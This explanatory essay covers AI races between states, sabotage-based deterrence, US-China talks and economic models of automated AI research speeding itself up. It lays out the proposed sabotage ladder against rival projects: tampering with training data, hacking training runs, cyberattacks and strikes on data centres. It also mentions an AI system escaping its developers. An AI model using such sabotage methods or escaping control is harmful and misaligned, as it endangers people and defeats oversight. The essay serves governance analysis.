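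Their table, however, scores falling victim to a rival's race only one point below a shared race, even though they assume that a state considers being at a rival's mercy the worst possible outcome. Changing that score from 0 to −10 raises the required probability from one half to eleven in twelve. A government that thought this way would want very good evidence before it held back.

### Checking that a rival holds back

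Inspectors could supply some of that evidence, but governments are wary of them. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms treaties are so rare. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also reveal secrets that help its enemies. The problem is smaller when a weapon looks different from civilian goods and the economy does not depend on it. Neither is true of AI in general. Katzke and Futerman think both would be true of a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nothing in the economy would yet rely on its product.

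The size of a data centre is limited evidence of what it is used for. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a single training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. A data centre that large would be easy to spot by satellite. But AI companies also build very large data centres to serve customers, and an inspector cannot tell from satellite images whether the chips are being used for that or for research. Belfield describes a partial remedy, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work the chips are doing, which protects secrets but also makes it hard to tell automated research from ordinary business.

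Inspection is valuable mainly because it gives warning. If each side could detect cheating early enough to catch up, a state that held back would get at worst the 1 that a shared race brings, instead of the 0 in the table. Even a little trust would then make restraint the better choice. An intelligence explosion would make it much harder to detect cheating early enough, because a rival might make several years' worth of progress in the three months before a warning arrived.

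It also matters whether a race has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that it had not. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download the weights of many frontier models. If they were right, an American crash programme might have started the race its supporters wanted to win.

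### The threat of sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence that does not rely on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. If the threat works, no state tries to race ahead alone because doing so is no longer attractive.

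Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly drastic measures. The first is espionage, to learn what a rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers disrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They base this step on Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, then missile strikes on the data centre, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

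Hendrycks and colleagues say this is already the situation between the great powers, because large AI projects are hard to protect. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve this vulnerability through understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. They advise companies to secure their models against terrorists and rogue employees but consider protection against a superpower unrealistic and likely to provoke escalation. Harris and Harris recommend nearly the opposite, a project that Chinese intelligence cannot penetrate.

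Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's projects for this to work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and disrupt the projects. It is hard to imagine anyone striking that balance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms do not depend on any particular building, so sabotage could delay progress but not stop it. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be especially hard to detect, since it could happen in existing data centres with no new construction to photograph. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrongly believed that its own agents were isolated, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less than the company.

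Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. They suggest that trusted AI systems might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival complied. They also want the standoff to last only a limited time, while states develop such checks. The answer is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on much the same verification that a treaty would require.

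A second difficulty is agreeing on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI systems that help human researchers from fully autonomous AI research, which they think would lead to loss of control by default. But automation arrives gradually. A government that waited until no humans were involved might act too late, while one that acted at the first signs would be attacking ordinary companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that the leaders on both sides must already believe the theory. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not be deterred by the threat and will see sabotage as unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this danger by making the escalation ladder public, so that each side could recognise when an act of sabotage was meant to be limited.

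The most serious objection is that deterrence could lead to war. AI systems might become so good at repairing software flaws that cyberattacks on a major project would fail. Missiles would then be the only credible threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that suspects a hidden project, picks the wrong data centre and fires at it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states stockpile better cyberweapons, so that missiles stay a last resort, and build data centres far from cities. The distance should save lives if an attack comes, but it might also make leaders less reluctant to order one. But an unrestrained race could also lead to war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether that would be more dangerous than deterrence. They think deterrence is worth studying and are unsure whether governments should adopt it.

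### An allied project, a joint project or a halt

Other proposals would change who builds frontier AI or whether anyone does. Belfield wants the United States and its allies to build it in a public-private partnership with the companies. The partners would begin with a pilot, increase their investment as results came in, and absorb the remaining projects. A parallel agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose AI rules had not passed international inspection. Belfield thinks withholding chips is practical because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

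An allied project would have more governments watching it than an American one, and Belfield expects it to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse. His claim that it would be non-adversarial is harder to accept, because agreements with adversaries are the last phase of his plan. Beijing would see a powerful alliance gathering the world's best chips and researchers before receiving any assurances. Katzke and Futerman's argument about pre-emptive attack applies almost unchanged to such an alliance. Belfield also admits that his institutions might take years or decades to build, which is far too slow on Aschenbrenner's timetable.

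An AI project run jointly by several governments, including China's, would remove the main rival. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this idea, which some call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, to the Baruch Plan of 1946. Under that plan, the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because America would have kept its weapons until the controls were working. A joint AI project would raise a similar problem, since the leading country would have to share its methods before it knew whether its partners would stay. The members would also need to agree on what the system should do and who could shut it down. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in a joint project than in an American one.

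Barnett and Scher are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone. They prefer an international halt. They would first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical controls that would let countries stop frontier development when they chose. The halt would then last until researchers could justify confidence in resuming development, perhaps decades later. Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other futures and rate the danger in each.

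| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the comparison is too favourable to the halt, because its low scores depend on countries achieving and enforcing it, whereas light regulation already exists. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a drawback, and they concede that a halt would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues are more dismissive. They argue that armies want exactly the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and that each side would carry on in secret. This is a good objection to a voluntary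 pause, but a weaker one to Barnett and Scher's plan, which puts monitoring and enforcement first. Their Off Switch would also be useful to people who do not want a halt now, because it would keep a later halt possible.

### Pacing, and talks with China

Agreed pacing is less strict than a halt, because developers would continue, but no faster than they and outside evaluators could check the results. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026 he published the best-known call for pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed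 and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The companies began with the evaluators because a company can admit outside evaluators without giving up much, even if its competitors refuse, while a company that slows down alone may lose its customers. Coordinating the pace of development among companies is also a trust dilemma, and American companies cannot resolve it for Chinese companies, so Amodei's last step depends on governments.

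On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which say much the same thing, though the Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

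The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. A day later Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the wording that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control.

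These commitments cover how armies use AI, so each country can still develop it as fast as it likes. Bessent's wording also doesn't specify which military actions count as major. The incident channel may be the most useful part. If an AI system escaped its developers, a government could use the channel to explain this before the other side mistook the damage for an attack, which would make a standoff based on sabotage somewhat less dangerous.

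Washington tightened its chip restrictions a few days before the summit and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which reports no major breakthrough. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump may think America does better by racing than by mutual restraint, or he may doubt that China would keep its word. Inspections could ease that doubt, but they would do little to change his mind if he prefers to race. He and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

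## How automated AI research could accelerate itself

Aschenbrenner's case for a state project and Katzke and Futerman's case against a race both start from the idea of AI research that speeds itself up. Aschenbrenner's figure of ten times the present pace rests on his own judgement and that of colleagues. Others have used a model that economists apply to research in general. Much of their work builds on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from past data that the feedback from automation could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The field is small, and Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

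### The loop

When AI systems do AI research, better AI expands a company's research workforce, which then builds better AI. If a new model is cheaper to run, the company can run more copies of it, and if it is more capable, each copy can do more of the work.

Chan and colleagues derive their figure of at least millions of automated researchers from the number of tokens that one company can produce. They put OpenAI's capacity at roughly ten trillion tokens a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced about that many on average in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more tokens for a day's work than current models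 do.

The number of automated researchers could also grow quickly. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. Even at the slowest of those rates, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many automated researchers after about two years, an increase that took the American research population seven decades.

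Each idea can be found only once, which works against this acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Later improvements tend to take more effort, as they have in computer hardware, farming and drug development.

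### The model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much useful work a given amount of computing does. Let L be the amount of research labour. The proportional growth rate of A, written g, is then

g = c × L^a × A^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If b is 1, the same workforce makes proportional progress half as fast once A has doubled. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this form in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies.

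The returns to research effort, r, equal a divided by b. If a field keeps doubling its research input, r is roughly the number of times its software doubles for each doubling of the input. With an r of 1.5, doubling the effort eventually makes software about 2.8 times better.

As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring, and progress slows if hiring stops. Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation makes g proportional to A^(a−b). If a is larger than b, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

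L rises in proportion to A only if A measures how cheaply a company can run its models, but most available data concern how cheaply it can train them. Cheaper training gives the company a more capable model for the same money, and someone must then judge how many extra researchers the added capability is worth. Chan and colleagues treat a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of the workforce, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

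### A worked example

Suppose that a is 1 and r is 1.5, which makes b two-thirds. Set A to 1 at the moment of full automation and call the growth rate at that moment g0. Then g = g0 × A^k, where k = a − b = 1 − 1/r = 1/3. Since A grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate kg, and the solution is

g = g0 / (1 − k × g0 × t)

where t is the time in years.

If software efficiency starts out tripling every year, close to the half order of magnitude a year that Aschenbrenner assumes, g0 is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. Progress becomes ten times faster when the denominator falls to 0.1, after about 2.5 years. By then, software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start, a gain that would have taken 6.3 years at the original pace. If efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year, the tenfold speed-up takes about 1.5 years.

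When *r* is 0.8, *k* is −1/4 and the denominator grows, so a pace that starts at yearly tripling halves in about 3.6 years. The same formula gives the time to a tenfold speed-up for other values of *r*, with *a* still equal to 1.

| r | Efficiency tripling yearly at the start | Efficiency growing sixfold yearly at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never; the pace halves in 3.6 years | Never; the pace halves in 2.2 years |
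| 1.0 | Never; the pace stays constant | Never; the pace stays constant |
| 1.2 | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

These figures only illustrate how the model behaves. They assume that r stays constant and that only labour limits research. They also leave out the initial jump in labour by assuming that automated researchers at first achieve no more than the people they replaced. If millions of automated researchers replaced thousands of people, progress would presumably speed up at once, even if r were below 1 and the gain later faded.

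### Estimating r

The most widely used estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compare how fast research input and software efficiency grew in computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measure input by counting published papers in the scholarly database OpenAlex, and output with existing estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given result has fallen. These estimates give only one average rate per field, so Ho and Whitfill use a Bayesian method, which starts from loose assumptions about a and b and narrows them to the values that fit the data.

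Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval: 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, ranges from a loop that fades quickly to one that would speed up faster than any case in the table.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's resources instead of counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and its spending on computing at about 1.3. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, because it takes up roughly that share of research spending, and assumed that efficiency grew at about 1.1. Combined research input then grew at about 1.15, which makes r just under 1. Whether r for language models is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether one counts papers across the field or resources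 inside one company. Both methods also cover years in which computing grew as well as labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments need computing and its supply is fixed, every estimate should be cut to a third, which puts them all below 1.

Computer chess has a much better record of progress, because the playing strength of chess programs has been easy to track for decades. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes an earlier attempt to use that record. The estimate for chess was 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12 that Tadepalli derives from its standard error. The field with the best output data therefore provides weak evidence for a feedback loop that fades. But chess programs are a narrow kind of software, so their history may be a poor guide to language models.

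Flaws in the data could bias estimates of r in either direction. Counts of language-model papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came from computer vision. Measuring inputs by OpenAI's own staff and computing leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, which again suggests a higher r. Some inventions, however, help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains with plenty of computing and small gains with little. Some of the past progress attributed to software may therefore have depended on growing computing, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

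The model may also fail under such extreme conditions. Economists have checked it against inputs that grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but some discoveries have to follow others and experiments take time. Ho and Whitfill think more statistics on the existing data would add little. They would prefer experiments, such as ones that measure how much of past software progress came from better training data and how much from better algorithms.

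### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so a − b is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold speed-up requires 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software is making training more efficient. All nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

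The arithmetic is right, and the smooth formula from the worked example gives a similar answer, 15 months. The weak point is the value of a, 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated any work and each made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill admit that a value above 1 is unrealistic. They say they cannot estimate a and b separately from the data, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, and the speed also depends on a. With the same r, the smooth formula gives 21 months if a is 1, and three and a half years if a is 0.5, which allows for a lot of duplicated work.

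The starting pace matters just as much. Tadepalli combines several measures of software efficiency and gets a doubling time of about nine months, which would stretch the 17 months to nearly three years. Progress still accelerates under all of these changes, and even the slower versions would be extraordinary by historical standards, but they would give a legislature time to pass a law.

Chan and colleagues say their calculation holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits. The calculation requires software to become more than 350 times as efficient before then, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

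### Why each round of the loop takes time

In the worked example, with r at 1.5 and software tripling yearly, the denominator reaches zero after 2.7 years and the pace of progress becomes infinite. People who use such models generally conclude from this that the formula stops working before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks part of the problem is treating the loop as continuous.

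AI systems improve in rounds, in which a workforce designs a model, trains it, puts it to work and begins again. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions. If every round takes at least six months, at most five can finish in 2.7 years, and five finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

Progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If automated researchers took over the work of doubling chip speeds, each doubling would make them twice as fast and halve the wait for the next. Waits of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. But if the waits were one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their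 sum would grow without limit, so progress would not become infinite by any fixed date. Ord proves that when the rounds shorten fast enough, the improvements can be small and even get smaller, as long as they add up without limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short, but growth could still be faster than exponential. If some measure of AI ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow anything growing at a steady percentage rate, but would still be finite on every date. He considers this the more realistic kind of explosion. In the path he finds plausible, automation shortens the rounds and growth speeds up until the rounds can get no shorter. Progress then continues at a steady but much higher rate, and levels off as the software approaches some limit, which may be well below the greatest intelligence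 physically possible.

Ord's argument makes Chan and colleagues' 17 months look optimistic, but it doesn't contradict their definition of an explosion, which requires only that years of progress fit into months. In their calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days. Large training runs currently take three months or more, so if every round needed one, a single round would have to make software about 64 times better to match that pace. Companies might avoid this by repeatedly giving an existing model further training, which is faster. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which estimates of r don't take into account.

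He also points out that most of these models describe a growing number of AI workers, since A measures efficiency. They describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something like a lower bound, because the workers could also try to make their successors cleverer and would presumably do some of both. (Ord's own r is a different quantity, 1 + a − b, although it passes 1 in the same cases.)

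Modelling intelligence directly would require a scale for it, and the choice of scale can change the result. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some scales can even reach infinity without a dramatic change in ability. A system that stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task has an infinite average time between failures, but it has only reached 100% on that task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. It measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

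Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited period cannot reveal whether growth would eventually become infinite, because curves that match over that period can diverge later. The same caution applies, less strictly, to r, since an estimate from the past decade is some guide to the next few doublings but a much weaker guide to the ninth.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI-governance organisation GovAI, addresses part of the problem that Ord raises. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to large numbers of mediocre AI systems. He therefore divides research into many tasks and tracks both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of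 work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. He uses "efficiency" in an unusual sense, in which a model that writes better code for the same money counts as more efficient.

Tasks in Tadepalli's model depend on each other, so a shortage of work on one holds back the whole. If only efficiency rises, the number of AI workers grows, but they have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. With his central assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, automating half the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing. Automating nine-tenths could raise it about 370-fold. If only capability rises, the number of AI workers stays fixed, and the same computing has to cover more tasks. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough. Tadepalli gives each its own version of r, and both must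 exceed 1.

To estimate the returns for capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This assumes that METR's 96 test tasks are representative of AI research, though nobody has published a full list of the tasks that AI research involves. To estimate the returns for efficiency, he relies mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. He combines this with three estimates of training efficiency. He divides both growth rates by the growth rate of research staff, whose numbers have more than doubled each year.

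| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

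Returns just above the threshold of 1 can produce a slow explosion. A simulation with returns of 1.07 counts as an explosion because progress never stops accelerating, but at Tadepalli's rate of efficiency progress, the formula from the worked example gives about fifteen years for a tenfold speed-up. A good part of his 49% may therefore be accelerations too slow to force the emergency decisions that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

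His model omits the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also omits two things that could make an explosion more likely. The first is full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years, because the model assumes that people always do some of the tasks. The second is the full benefit of an AI system that chooses what to research better than any person. The model treats such a system only as more efficient at that task, although its judgement might help more than any number of extra workers.

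Tadepalli concludes from this result that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency without limiting capability. At his central estimate, it would have to lower the returns for efficiency by only about 6%. At the top of his range, it would have to lower them by about 60%, so officials could not choose a safe limit without much better data. Such a limit would also slow the fall in prices that lets hospitals and small firms afford AI. AI companies know what it costs them to run each model at a given standard, and regular reports of those costs would narrow the range more than further work on public prices could.

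## What could hold the acceleration back

Chan and colleagues get their tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half by assuming that only labour limits AI research. Eth and Davidson note in their article for Forethought that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and that each new generation of AI could take months to train. Other writers point to tasks that AI can't do, a shortage of data, and limits on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Any of these could stretch an acceleration from months to years, or make it level off early.

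### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as labour. Automation could supply almost unlimited labour but not more chips. How much research accelerates therefore depends largely on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A high σ means that one input easily replaces the other. If research labour L and research compute K have equal weight, research output F is

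F = (½ K^s + ½ L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ at 0.5, s is −1 and the formula reduces to 2KL/(K + L). One unit of each input then gives an output of 1. Ten units of labour on the same compute give 1.8, and even unlimited labour gives only 2. The table shows output for other values of σ, with compute fixed at one unit. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K times L.)

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
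|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Even at the ceiling, research output would still double whenever the company doubled its chips, so progress would continue. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, it is 16 times the starting output at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 would therefore still allow a very large acceleration, though not an endless one.

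Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only r above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, which is the reasoning behind Ho and Whitfill's cut to a third. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any automation.

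Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ measures the size of that response. They took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from cloud rental rates. The four companies provided 27 yearly observations in total.

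The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. At that value, labour could easily replace compute, and a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The result reverses if experiments must grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu tested this by measuring research compute as the number of frontier-size training runs it could support. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier training run in the same proportion.

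The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they were replacing labour with it. The other uses the price of a frontier-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments too, as buyers usually do when they can't replace something that has become more expensive.

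Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same level every year, so they acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong". The baseline estimate has better data, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The baseline estimate also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is on the other side of the threshold. All the data come from years when staff and compute grew together, which is very different from millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips.

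Researchers may be able to avoid the problem by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size predicts what will happen at full size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion, because automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and they expect that more research could improve the methods. They also accept that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in much larger models, and they consider the evidence on compute mixed.

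*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a different reply, based on an imagined AI company with today's compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with a huge, fast automated workforce to make correspondingly more. But the gain need not match the loss. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth divides output by about 5.5, while increasing it tenfold multiplies output by only about 1.8. The thought experiment therefore shows that today's researchers are valuable, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of adding a million more.

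### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can take over 90 days of the work. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, about five times as fast as before. If AI does its part a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over ten days. The tenth of the work that AI can't take over limits the speed-up to a factor of ten, however good AI becomes at the rest.

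Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the total speed-up when only part of the work gets faster. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the total speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/S). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science, where faster thinking does little to shorten steps such as peer review. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole process would go only about 65% faster.

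Amdahl's law treats the share of work that AI cannot do as fixed, although automation keeps reducing it. When AI can do nine-tenths of the work, the law limits the speedup to a factor of ten. If AI learned to do half of the remaining tenth, the limit would rise to twenty, and another halving would raise it to forty. The law also assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks and gets a limit of about 370 for the same nine-tenths. Without substitution, his formula also gives ten.

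*Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR in which an AI agent is like a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot quickly clears the lower branches, including apples that people had missed, and then its returns fall sharply. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. In the model, a thousand more robots of the same height would soon run out of apples they could reach. The acceleration continues only if each generation of agents makes discoveries that enable the next to find improvements that earlier agents couldn't.

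Progress outside software could also help sustain the acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more automated researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would be enough. As a rough illustration, suppose a software improvement supplies 80% of the extra research effort that the next equal improvement needs. The software loop alone would fade, but it would speed up if better chips and higher revenue supplied another 30%.

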